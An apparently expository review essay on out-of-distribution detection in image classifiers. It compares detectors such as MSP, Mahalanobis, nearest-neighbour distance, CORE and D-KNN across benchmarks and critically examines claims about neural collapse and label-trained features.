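Accuracy can also raise AUROC without changing how a network responds to OOD inputs. Misclassified ID images tend to get low top probabilities, so MSP confuses them with OOD images. AUROC over all ID images is a weighted average:

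$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, and the two terms compare OOD inputs with correctly and incorrectly classified ID inputs. Krumpl and colleagues measured both:

| Detector | Correctly classified ID inputs | Misclassified ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 |
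| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

With these averages, raising accuracy by ten percentage points would raise MSP's AUROC by 2.3 points even if neither column changed. Nearest-neighbour distance would gain 0.5 points, and GRAM, which uses feature statistics from layers throughout the network, would gain nothing. Part of the correlation between accuracy and detection may therefore be a by-product of the score.

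The kind of OOD input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor in the study. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE, a detector that rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank, but like several other leading methods, it performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, which depend less on the size of particular activations. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, though a smaller test on vision transformers, a different architecture, suggested the same pattern.

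### Testing the features directly

Li and colleagues' small network was 95% accurate on its own classes of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, but its features were barely useful for detecting dogs (an AUROC of 53.7%). Cats were the only animals in its training data, so any feature that separates animals from vehicles would be enough to identify cats, and dogs have those features too.

To look for the same problem in ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the penultimate features of ID and OOD images, each marked as ID or OOD. A real detector never has that information. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers, using Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD datasets. ImageNet-OOD contains unseen classes and is designed to limit other differences from ImageNet. On the harder datasets, the oracle still confused some held-out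 ID and OOD images.

Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% "irreducible", which is too strong. The gap is irreducible for linear detectors, but Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance are not linear. In Zhang and Wischik's bell-curve example, the ID and OOD data have the same centre but the OOD curve is narrower, so no linear classifier can beat an AUROC of 50%. But if the ID curve is ten times as wide as the OOD curve, treating points near the centre as OOD gives an AUROC of about 94%.

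Training for labels also can't explain all of the oracle's errors. Li and colleagues repeated the test on larger networks, including a very large DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of images without labels. Its gap on ImageNet-OOD was still over five percentage points.

Even when the features separate ID from OOD inputs, a detector may give too much weight to the wrong directions. Li and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

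The improvement depends on knowing which OOD inputs to expect. For the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance better at detecting ImageNet-OOD and worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Methods that choose directions from ID data alone, such as ViM, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

Lee and Kang measured the same difficulty with 11 ImageNet networks and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear detector to the features using some OOD data. They then tested it either on new images from the same OOD dataset or on an OOD dataset that the fitting had left out. For comparison, they used a score based on distances to the class means, which needs no OOD data and has no constants to tune. The average AUROCs were:

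| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score, no OOD data | 89.13 | 80.84 |
| Linear fit, same OOD dataset | 98.91 | 94.51 |
| Linear fit, new OOD dataset | 91.65 | 74.70 |

With ImageNet, about a quarter of the linear fit's advantage carried over to a new dataset. With CIFAR-100, none of it did, and the fitted detector performed worse than the one that had seen no OOD data.

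Lee and Kang's 98.91% need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that an oracle makes errors. Lee and Kang argue that the linear fit mostly learns to recognise a particular dataset, which it could do from photographic style, for example, without recognising that the classes are new. ImageNet-OOD has fewer such clues.

Scores that use only the logits have further problems. Across 14 ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues found that such scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network rightly spreads its probability across several labels, and a logit-based score then marks the photograph as OOD. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 60%. Logit-based scores also make the opposite error. The network classifies pictures of striped textures as confidently as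 ordinary ID images, so these scores detect them at close to chance.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on MultiNLI, the dataset it trained on, but logit-based scores accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, as in-distribution. This is weaker evidence than it looks because SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so accepting an SNLI example is not a failure if the model labels it correctly.

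### Domain Bench

ImageNet and CIFAR contain many kinds of objects, whereas a medical or industrial classifier may train on only one kind of picture. Yang and colleagues built Domain Bench to test detection in that setting, where their theorem predicts that networks will lose domain features. Its 11 datasets cover butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, diseased leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses.

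For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes as in-domain OOD inputs, trained on the rest, and repeated this five times with different random seeds. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight other datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and chest X-rays.

They trained networks in three ways:

- They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, for 300 passes through the data with the cross-entropy loss.
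- They fine-tuned a small DINOv2 network for 75 passes with the same loss.
- They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 500 passes with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

They also tested a remedy called domain filtering, which adds a frozen copy of DINOv2 that was not trained on the narrow dataset. The filter measures the distance from an input to its 50th-closest training image in DINOv2's features. It flags the input as OOD if that distance exceeds a threshold set so that 99% of the training images pass. An ordinary detector that uses the label-trained network then checks the inputs that pass.

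For the fine-tuned ResNet-50, FPR95 in per cent was as follows. The averages leave out rocks, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Detector | In-domain OOD | Out-of-domain OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (MSP) | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbour with domain filter | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| Nearest neighbour in frozen DINOv2 alone | 79.7 | 0.9 |

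Without the filter, even the best of these scores accepted 16% of pictures from different domains. The filter cut the errors of nearest-neighbour distance on those pictures by about 90%. It made almost no difference to in-domain errors, as expected from its design, because a satellite image of an unseen kind of land is still a satellite image and so passes the filter.

The other two training methods gave similar results. With nearest-neighbour distance, the filter reduced out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.4% to 3.2% for the fine-tuned DINOv2 and from 32.9% to 3.2% for the contrastive network. In-domain FPR95 rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.2% for DINOv2 and from 61.5% to 63.8% for the contrastive network.

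The most direct evidence about the effect of training for labels comes from comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 0.9% of out-of-domain inputs and 79.7% of in-domain ones. After fine-tuning, it wrongly accepted 25.4% and 61.9%. Training for labels therefore made out-of-domain detection worse and in-domain detection better. A detector for unseen diseases or kinds of land needs features that distinguish one class from another, and training for labels helps a network learn them.

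The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits when the training data are medical images. In the detailed results, however, the network trained on colon tissue has a softmax FPR95 of 38.2% for digits, and 53.0% is its average over all eight out-of-domain datasets. The same network accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays and 96.1% of textures.

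Yang and colleagues also use the chest X-rays to argue that detectors fail on nearby domains, citing an FPR95 of 41.0% for ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values. Since plain softmax accepted only 3.3% of the same X-rays, that failure is due to ReAct and not to missing features. With satellite images, however, softmax accepted more of the pictures that look nothing like satellite images (49.8%) than of the images showing unseen kinds of land (41.3%).

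The rock dataset shows a weakness of the filter. Rock images vary so much, with outliers such as a marble countertop, that a threshold loose enough to accept 99% of them also accepts many unrelated pictures. At that threshold, the filter only reduced nearest-neighbour FPR95 on out-of-domain inputs from 61.8% to 52.5%. Accepting 98% of rock images instead lowered FPR95 to 27.9%, but also rejected about another 1% of genuine rock images.

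DINOv2 may have seen many of the ordinary photographs in the test, or pictures like them, during its own training. Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays partly for this reason, because they consider both X-rays and colon tissue unfamiliar to DINOv2. When colon tissue was the training set, frozen DINOv2 accepted only 0.1% of the X-rays.

Domain Bench establishes that detectors using label-trained features often miss out-of-domain inputs, but it gives less support to compression as the cause. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, similar ResNet-50 networks kept very different shares of their feature variance within classes. If losing that variance were the main problem, networks that kept more of it should detect out-of-domain inputs better. Setting those shares beside the Domain Bench results for nearest-neighbour distance shows no such pattern:

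| Training data | Variance within classes | Out-of-domain FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.9% | 13.2% |
| Food | 2.0% | 62.7% |
| Satellite images | 6.5% | 31.3% |
| Kidney tissue | 7.2% | 31.6% |
| Waste | 77.2% | 33.3% |
| Rocks | 89.5% | 61.8% |

The network trained on colon tissue had the most compressed features and did best, while the network trained on rocks had the least compressed features and was among the worst. Six datasets are too few to be conclusive, and variance within classes may be unrelated to domain. But variation in the features clearly isn't enough unless it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

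### Varied and narrow data, near and far inputs

The table below compares AUROCs for varied and narrow training data. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Wang and colleagues, the ImageNet figures from Lee and Kang, and the rest from Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50. Networks and test sets differ between rows, so only large gaps mean much.

| Training data | Detector | Far or out-of-domain | Near or in-domain |
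|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 93.4 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet | ViM | 99.3 | 76.5 |
| Narrow datasets | MSP | 87.4 | 78.3 |
| Narrow datasets | Mahalanobis | 94.4 | 78.4 |
| Narrow datasets | Nearest neighbour with domain filter | 99.2 | 75.8 |

Label-trained features usually suffice when the training data are varied, the OOD inputs are far from them, and the detector suits the network. They are less dependable when the training data are narrow. Mahalanobis distance averages 94.4% out of domain, but its FPR95 ranges from 3.8% for kidney tissue to 52.1% for food. A frozen pretrained network is safer for detecting out-of-domain inputs, even for rocks, where the filter's 99% threshold was too loose. At the threshold that accepts 95% of rock images, nearest-neighbour distance in frozen DINOv2 accepted 6.6% of out-of-domain inputs, compared with 44.2% for Mahalanobis distance in the label-trained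 network.

New classes that resemble the training classes are difficult to detect whether the training data are varied or narrow. On SSB-hard, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 72.1% for softmax and 77.4% for SCALE, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's thousand varied classes. At the usual threshold, softmax accepted 74% of the inputs from unseen classes and SCALE accepted 68%.

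CIFAR-10 looks like an exception, with an AUROC of 91.8% on held-out classes, but that figure is an average over several unseen classes, and the network was trained on six others. Li and colleagues' network was trained on three, and it failed on dogs because cats were the only animals among them. Detection of a near input seems to depend less on how varied the training data is overall than on whether telling some pair of training classes apart required the features that distinguish the new class.

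Narrow data can also be hard to classify. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) evaluates models that identify types of epileptic seizure from recordings of brain activity. The models were only 55% to 74% accurate on the types they had trained on. At detecting unknown types, softmax had an AUROC of 55.1% and the energy score had 64.2%. A better classifier might well be a better detector here, as it was for Vaze and colleagues. The models hadn't learned the labels well, so their poor detection doesn't show that label-trained features are inadequate.

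In-domain inputs are therefore the strongest reason to look beyond label-trained features. A domain filter can't detect them, and frozen DINOv2 features do worse on them than label-trained ones. More information about the classes themselves might help, for example about the dog's body as well as its head.

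## Is the missing information gone, or only unread?

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input for two reasons. The network may have erased the difference between that input and its training data. For example, if a dog and a strange animal with a dog-like head end up with the same feature vector, no feature-based score can separate them. Or the features may still contain the difference, but the detector doesn't use it. In that case, a better score may be enough, without retraining.

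Some information goes unused, since Li and colleagues' oracle often separated features that ordinary scores failed to separate. But unlike the oracle, a real detector has to find the useful directions from ID data alone.

### Splitting a feature vector

Suppose a network has three penultimate features and three classes, with these weight vectors in its last layer:

$$w_{\text{cat}} = (2,0,0), \quad w_{\text{dog}} = (-1,1,0), \quad w_{\text{rabbit}} = (-1,-1,0)$$

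Suppose also that each class mean, measured from the overall average, points the same way as its weight vector. The class subspace is then the plane of the first two features, and the residual is whatever lies along the third. An input with features (4, 1, 2) splits into

$$(4,1,2) = \underbrace{(4,1,0)}_{\text{class subspace}} + \underbrace{(0,0,2)}_{\text{residual}}$$

With no added constants, its logits are 8, −3 and −5. Inputs with features (4, 1, −2) and (4, 1, 200) also have these logits, so MSP and the energy score can't distinguish the three, no matter how unusual the last one is.

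Distance-based scores use the third feature, but they may give it too little weight. Suppose cats vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first feature and 0.05 along the third. A real cat 0.6 from the class mean along the first feature is 1.2 standard deviations out, which is ordinary. An OOD input 0.4 from the mean along the third is 8 standard deviations out. A score based on plain distance would still rate the real cat as more unusual. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this, but it has to estimate the spread in hundreds of directions, and small errors in the directions with the least spread can distort the result.

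### CORE: adding the direction of the residual

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, combine the energy score with a second score that depends on a residual. They define the residual differently, by removing only the part of the feature vector that lies along the weight vector of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$z_\parallel = \frac{z^\top w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad z_\perp = z - z_\parallel$$

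The method has four steps:

1. For each class, average $z_\perp$ over some training images and scale the result to length one. This gives a typical residual direction for the class.
2. For a new input, find the predicted class and take the cosine of the angle between the input's $z_\perp$ and that class's typical direction.
3. Compute the energy score.
4. Standardise both scores, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and add them.

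In the example above, the network classifies both (4, 1, 2) and (4, 1, −2) as cats, with the same energy score. Their residuals are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, −2). If the typical direction for cats is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 0.98 and −0.45, so the second input looks much less like a cat.

Yang, Kim and Bahk tested five networks, each on eight OOD datasets, against 16 other detectors. The average AUROCs were:

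| Network and training data | Energy alone | Residual direction alone | CORE | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 85.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 83.6 |

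Adding the residual direction helped every network. CORE had the best overall average, although its lead on two of the three ImageNet networks was tiny, and a combination of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance beat it easily on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough for CORE to estimate the typical directions, whereas nearest-neighbour distance on ViT-B rose from 44.8% to 77.8% when it could search the whole training set.

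The gains on unfamiliar classes were less consistent. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, CORE raised the AUROC on house numbers from the energy score's 83.5% to 89.5%, but lowered it from 79.2% to 77.4% on CIFAR-10, whose classes resemble the training classes. With Swin-B, CORE also helped on inputs that resemble the training data, raising the AUROC on SSB-hard from 79.1% to 83.1%.

The classifier doesn't discard all of $z_\perp$, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe it that way. In the example, $z_\perp$ for the first input is (0, 1, 2), and changing the 1 to 0 would change the logits for dog and rabbit, which the energy score also depends on. The two scores had correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases examined, so a right angle between two parts of a vector doesn't make the scores independent.

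ViT-B has 768 penultimate features and 1,000 weight vectors, enough for the weight vectors to span the whole feature space. If they do, every part of the feature vector affects the logits, and the features can be recovered exactly from all 1,000 logits. The improvement from 79.3% to 84.3% would then come from information that was already in the logits but that the energy score lost by reducing them to one number.

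### Measuring the two parts separately

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, use a split closer to the class subspace and residual. They scale the training features to length one and apply principal component analysis. For CIFAR-10 they keep the nine leading directions, the number a fully collapsed ten-class network would use. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they keep enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. The remaining directions form the residual.

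In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the principal part had 28 times the variance of the residual, so the residual had little influence on ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. Their method, D-KNN, measures nearest-neighbour distance in each part separately. It standardises the two distances using ID data and gives them equal weight. The average FPR95 figures were:

| Network and training data | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN | Best other detector |
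|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 26.7 | 46.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 17.6 | 19.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.1 | 54.6 | 53.6 |

The split improved nearest-neighbour distance for all five networks, which is good evidence that the plain distance had underused the residual. But the gain on ImageNet was small, and results got worse on some individual datasets. On ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers, FPR95 rose from 64.9% to 74.5%.

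The paper's most striking result is for handwritten digits, where D-KNN cut the CIFAR-100 WideResNet's FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. But the logits already separated these digits almost perfectly, since the energy score accepted only 0.01% of them, so we can learn little from this case about information hidden in the residual. The abstract also reports that AUROC for images with Gaussian noise rose from 79.7% to 94.9%, but the lower figure is for MSP, and plain nearest-neighbour distance already reached 93.4%.

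Peng and colleagues also offer a proof that neural collapse makes their method work. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the distance for ID inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average OOD and ID distances. With a threshold halfway across the gap, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake to at most

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If $\Delta$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the limit is 4%. Halving $\sigma$ reduces it to 1%. As the training features collapse, $\sigma$ shrinks and the false alarms disappear.

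The proof assumes that $\Delta$ stays above zero, though, which is the point in dispute. If the network gives OOD inputs the same residuals as ID inputs, there is no gap to magnify. The inequality also bounds only false alarms on ID inputs. To bound the number of missed OOD inputs, the proof would need a further assumption about how widely their distances vary.

### Looking in earlier layers

Information missing from the penultimate features may still be present in earlier layers. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) averaged each channel of an early layer over the image and fitted a one-class support vector machine to the averages. This method draws a boundary around the training data without OOD examples.

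With a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector worked best at the thirteenth residual layer. On TinyImageNet, its FPR95 was 7.9%, compared with 19.9% for ODIN, 36.2% for softmax and 68.4% for Mahalanobis distance near the output. Abdelzad and colleagues argued that late layers specialise in separating the classes, while earlier ones keep features common to the whole dataset.

They chose the layer using TinyImageNet itself, which inflates that result, although the same layer was also the best for three other OOD datasets. A bigger worry is that the early layer may have detected traces of image resizing rather than unfamiliar classes. TinyImageNet and two of the other datasets consisted of larger pictures shrunk to CIFAR's size, which may leave such traces in the pixels.

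A more recent method follows an input through the whole network. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, begin with an identity that separates what the final features reveal from what the earlier layers add. Let $E$ be the final features and $R$ the features at all earlier layers, and let $P$ and $Q$ be their distributions for ID and OOD inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how much two distributions differ, splits into two terms:

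$$D(P_{R,E}\,\Vert\,Q_{R,E}) = D(P_E\,\Vert\,Q_E) + \mathbb{E}_{e\sim P_E}\, D(P_{R\mid E=e}\,\Vert\,Q_{R\mid E=e})$$

The first term is the difference visible in the final features. The second is the difference that remains among inputs with the same final features. If every layer were reversible, we could recompute the earlier layers from the last one, and the second term would be zero. Real networks can lose information from one layer to the next, but we can't tell from the identity how much they lose or whether a detector can use it.

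To find out, De la Jara and colleagues average the training features of each class at every layer. For a new input, they subtract the predicted class's average from the features at each layer to get a class residual, which includes differences both inside and outside the class subspace. A small network trained on ID data predicts each layer's residual from the previous layer's residual. The input's "surprise" is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its usual size. The method then removes the part of the surprise that can be predicted from an ordinary final-layer score and adds 0.3 times the rest to that score.

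They tested 38 networks on several benchmarks. Leaving out cases where detection was already nearly perfect, 152 combinations of network and benchmark remained. Average FPR95 before and after adding the surprise was:

| Starting score | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9 → 40.8 | 24.8 → 19.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6 → 38.0 | 24.1 → 13.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 51.9 → 46.6 | 29.2 → 18.5 |
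| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2 → 45.5 | 22.4 → 18.6 |

Mahalanobis++ scales the final features to length one before measuring distance. The extra evidence improved its overall FPR95 in 131 of the 152 cases. Every score improved more on far inputs than on near ones. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that a near input usually looks like a plausible member of some training class and so takes much the same path through the network.

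X-Mahalanobis already pools several layers. Without surprise added, it accepted fewer far inputs than Mahalanobis++ (22.4% against 24.8%) but more near ones (46.2% against 42.9%). The two detectors differ in other ways too, but a smaller experiment in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found a similar pattern. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding features from an earlier stage raised the AUROC on house numbers from 89.9% to 91.6%, while the AUROC on unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 stayed at about 89.6%. That comparison used one training run of each version.

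However, early layers do hold detail about classes. De la Jara and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the changes between layers of frozen networks and combined them with a classifier on the final features. Accuracy improved in 71 of 72 combinations of network and dataset, by 4.4 percentage points on average and by 9.8 points for distinguishing car models. Near-OOD detection needs fine distinctions like these. But the classifiers were trained on labelled examples of every car model, so they could learn which details mattered. A detector has no labelled examples of the classes it is supposed to catch.

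### Missing familiar features, or new ones?

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that detectors built on learned features respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. According to Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Dietterich and Guyer regard this behavior as an inevitable consequence of using learned representations. The hypothesis fits the observation that images of new classes usually produce weaker activations in the last layer, which is also why the largest logit works as a detection score.

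Suppose a dog's head, fur and tail each add 3 to the dog logit, so a typical dog scores 9. A chair has none of these features and scores 0, so it is easy to flag. But a real dog with its head behind a fence scores 6, while an unknown animal with wings and a dog-like head, fur and tail scores 9. A threshold on the logit would reject the partly hidden dog before the winged animal.

If the network has no feature that responds to wings, the penultimate features contain no information about them and no rescaling will help. But if wings happen to push the features in an unusual direction, a residual score could detect the shift. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency of trained networks, and how strictly it holds depends on how they respond to things they never had to learn.

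Sivaprasad and Fritz tried to detect novelty directly by comparing the network's computation with its input. They worked on anomaly detection, where training provides a single normal class. Their familiarity score is the distance from an image's features to the two closest training images. For the novelty score they used a B-cos network, whose calculation for any given image reduces exactly to one linear transformation, $\theta(x)$. Training pushes this transformation to line up with the parts of the image that the network uses. The novelty score is

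$$1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

so it rises when much of the image plays no part in the network's output. To detect unfamiliar objects, as opposed to scratches and similar defects, they compare the transformation with the features at a later layer instead of with the pixels.

Adding the novelty score helped with some closely related classes. When dogs were normal and wolves were the anomaly, performance rose from 0.78 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. For birds against kangaroos, it rose from 0.87 to 0.96. For trucks against pick-up trucks, it stayed at 0.83.

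Across eight benchmarks, the method was modestly better than the best earlier one. The paper gives an average AUROC of 95.3%, but its eight results average 94.6%, compared with 93.9% for the earlier method. It also reports about 40% fewer errors on three of the benchmarks, but the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a working system. A network can also leave much of an image unexplained when the image is not out-of-distribution, as with an ordinary dog on an unusual sofa.

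### Does neural collapse help or harm detection?

If training discards information needed for detection, tighter classes should make detection worse. The evidence is mixed. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that neural collapse helps detection.

They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and inserted two extra layers before the classifier. The weights of these layers stay frozen in the evenly spaced arrangement that neural collapse produces, and the output vectors all have length one. A separate penalty spreads out the features before the extra layers, because the authors also wanted features that would transfer to new classification tasks. They measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes with the spread between them, so a lower value means tighter classes. The detector was the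 energy score, tested on eight OOD datasets:

| Network | Collapse measure, standard → modified | FPR95, standard → modified |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766 → 0.393 | 94.9 → 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 → 0.341 | 97.4 → 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.467 → 2.748 | 90.2 → 83.2 |

The standard networks are a very weak baseline. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, so VGG17 was no better than chance and ResNet-18 was worse. The modified networks also differ from the standard ones in several ways. When Harun and colleagues let the extra VGG17 layers train normally instead of freezing them, FPR95 was 74.0%, so most of the improvement over the standard network didn't depend on the frozen weights.

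The degree of collapse doesn't predict the results very well either. ViT-Tiny improved although its classes became slightly looser. With one frozen layer instead of two, VGG17 had slightly tighter classes (0.375) but a much worse FPR95 of 87.4%. A wider version had the tightest classes of all (0.320) and an FPR95 of 69.7%. Across the layers of a single VGG17, tighter classes went with better detection (correlation 0.77). But later layers are more collapsed and also closer to the classifier's output, so collapse may not be the cause.

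Ray found the opposite effect with CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5. Average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%.

This comparison uses one training run of each version. Five runs with the penalty had average AUROCs from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If runs without it vary as much, a gap of 1.2 points between two independent runs would not be unusual. The gap for unseen CIFAR-100 classes was also 1.2 points, but it is more suggestive because the standard deviation there was only 0.4 points. Confirming it would still require repeated runs without the penalty.

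The two studies don't measure the same thing:

| | Harun and colleagues | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 100 ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 |
| What forces the classes together | frozen layers with evenly spaced directions, and features of length one | a penalty on distance from the class centre |
| Features affected | extra layers after the encoder | the features used for both classification and detection |
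| Detector | energy score | a small network combining Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and entropy |
| OOD examples used to build the detector | none | house numbers and random noise |

CenterLoss makes each class compact but doesn't require the class means to be evenly spaced, so it produces only part of neural collapse. Compactness may also affect the detectors differently. Very compact classes make the covariance matrix harder to estimate, which Ray suggests could damage Mahalanobis distance, whereas the energy score doesn't use a covariance matrix.

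Both results are consistent with the idea that the effect of collapse on detection depends on where OOD inputs end up. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 1, and an OOD input lies 0.5 from the class mean, well inside the class. If training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1 but doesn't move the OOD input, the input is now five standard deviations from the mean and easy to detect. If training also pulls the OOD input to 0.05 from the mean, it is still only half a standard deviation away. Measurements on ID data would show the same collapse in both cases.

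## Why learn weakly label-related features, and how?

A better score can't recover a difference that the network has discarded, so Zhao and Cao train a second network to supply features that the first one lacks. They call the first network's output the label-discriminative representation and the second's the distribution-discriminative representation. The second name is a little misleading, since both networks train on the same labelled ID images and neither is trained to tell ID inputs from OOD ones.

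Zhao and Cao's opening illustration shows a dog and an unfamiliar object. In the published version, the label-trained network labels both as dogs, with confidence 1.00 for the dog and 0.98 for the object. Part of the object resembles a dog's head, but the rest suggests "bag", whereas a real dog's head and body both suggest "dog". A representation based on the body should therefore agree with the label-trained one on ID inputs and disagree with it on many OOD inputs.

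Zhao and Cao see this as a way around the limits of earlier methods. Post-hoc detectors can use only the information that the label-trained network kept. Methods that retrain a network to be less confident on OOD inputs rely on a prior idea of what those inputs will look like, which may be wrong. A second network trained on ID images avoids both problems, provided it learns different features from the first.

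### Leftover label information

Zhao and Cao derive their method from the information bottleneck. Let $D$ be the label-trained network's representation and $C$ the second one. The image $X$ determines $D$, so knowing $D$ as well as $X$ reveals nothing more about the label, and $I(X;Y) = I(X,D;Y)$. The chain rule of mutual information then gives

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y\mid D)$$

The last term can't be negative, so $D$ has no more information about the label than the image does. Zhao and Cao conclude that $D$ has less, and that some label information is left for a second network to learn.

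That doesn't follow, because the last term can be zero. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020), which Zhao and Cao cite for the chain rule, defines a representation as sufficient when this term is zero. In the toy dataset of cats and dogs, the head alone is sufficient. Zhao and Cao also describe label-discriminative representations as sufficient for classification in their introduction, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation.

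They next assume that a representation $C$ exists which holds the leftover label information and shares none with $D$, so that $I(X;Y\mid D) = I(C;Y)$. Substituting this into the chain rule gives

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y)$$

For the toy dataset, with $D$ as the head and $C$ as the body, the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0.531, or 1 = 1.531. The correct equation counts only what the body adds once the head is known:

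$$I(D,C;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(C;Y\mid D)$$

This gives 1 = 1 + 0.

The assumed equation does hold for some data. Suppose there are four equally common classes: black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs. If $D$ records only the species and $C$ only the colour, each contains one bit of information about the label, and together they contain two. But a classifier that used $D$ alone would get half the images wrong.

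An accurate classifier leaves much less over. With ten equally common classes, the label has an entropy of 3.32 bits. A ResNet-18 can label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and by Fano's inequality the uncertainty that remains after seeing its features is at most

$$H_b(0.05) + 0.05\log_2 9 = 0.445 \text{ bits}$$

If the assumed equation were true, $C$ would contain at most 0.445 bits of information about the label, and the same inequality would limit a classifier using $C$ to an accuracy of about 40%. Yet Zhao and Cao report that their second network classifies CIFAR-10 only slightly less accurately than the first. Most of the second network's information about the label must therefore also be in the first.

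### An objective that works against itself

The assumption matters because it leads to the training objective. Zhao and Cao choose $C$ to maximise

$$I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C) - \alpha\, I(D;C)$$

The first two terms are the information bottleneck's label and compression terms, and the third penalises any overlap with the first network. But two representations that both predict the label must overlap. For any $D$ and $C$,

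$$I(D;C) \ge I(D;Y) + I(C;Y) - H(Y)$$

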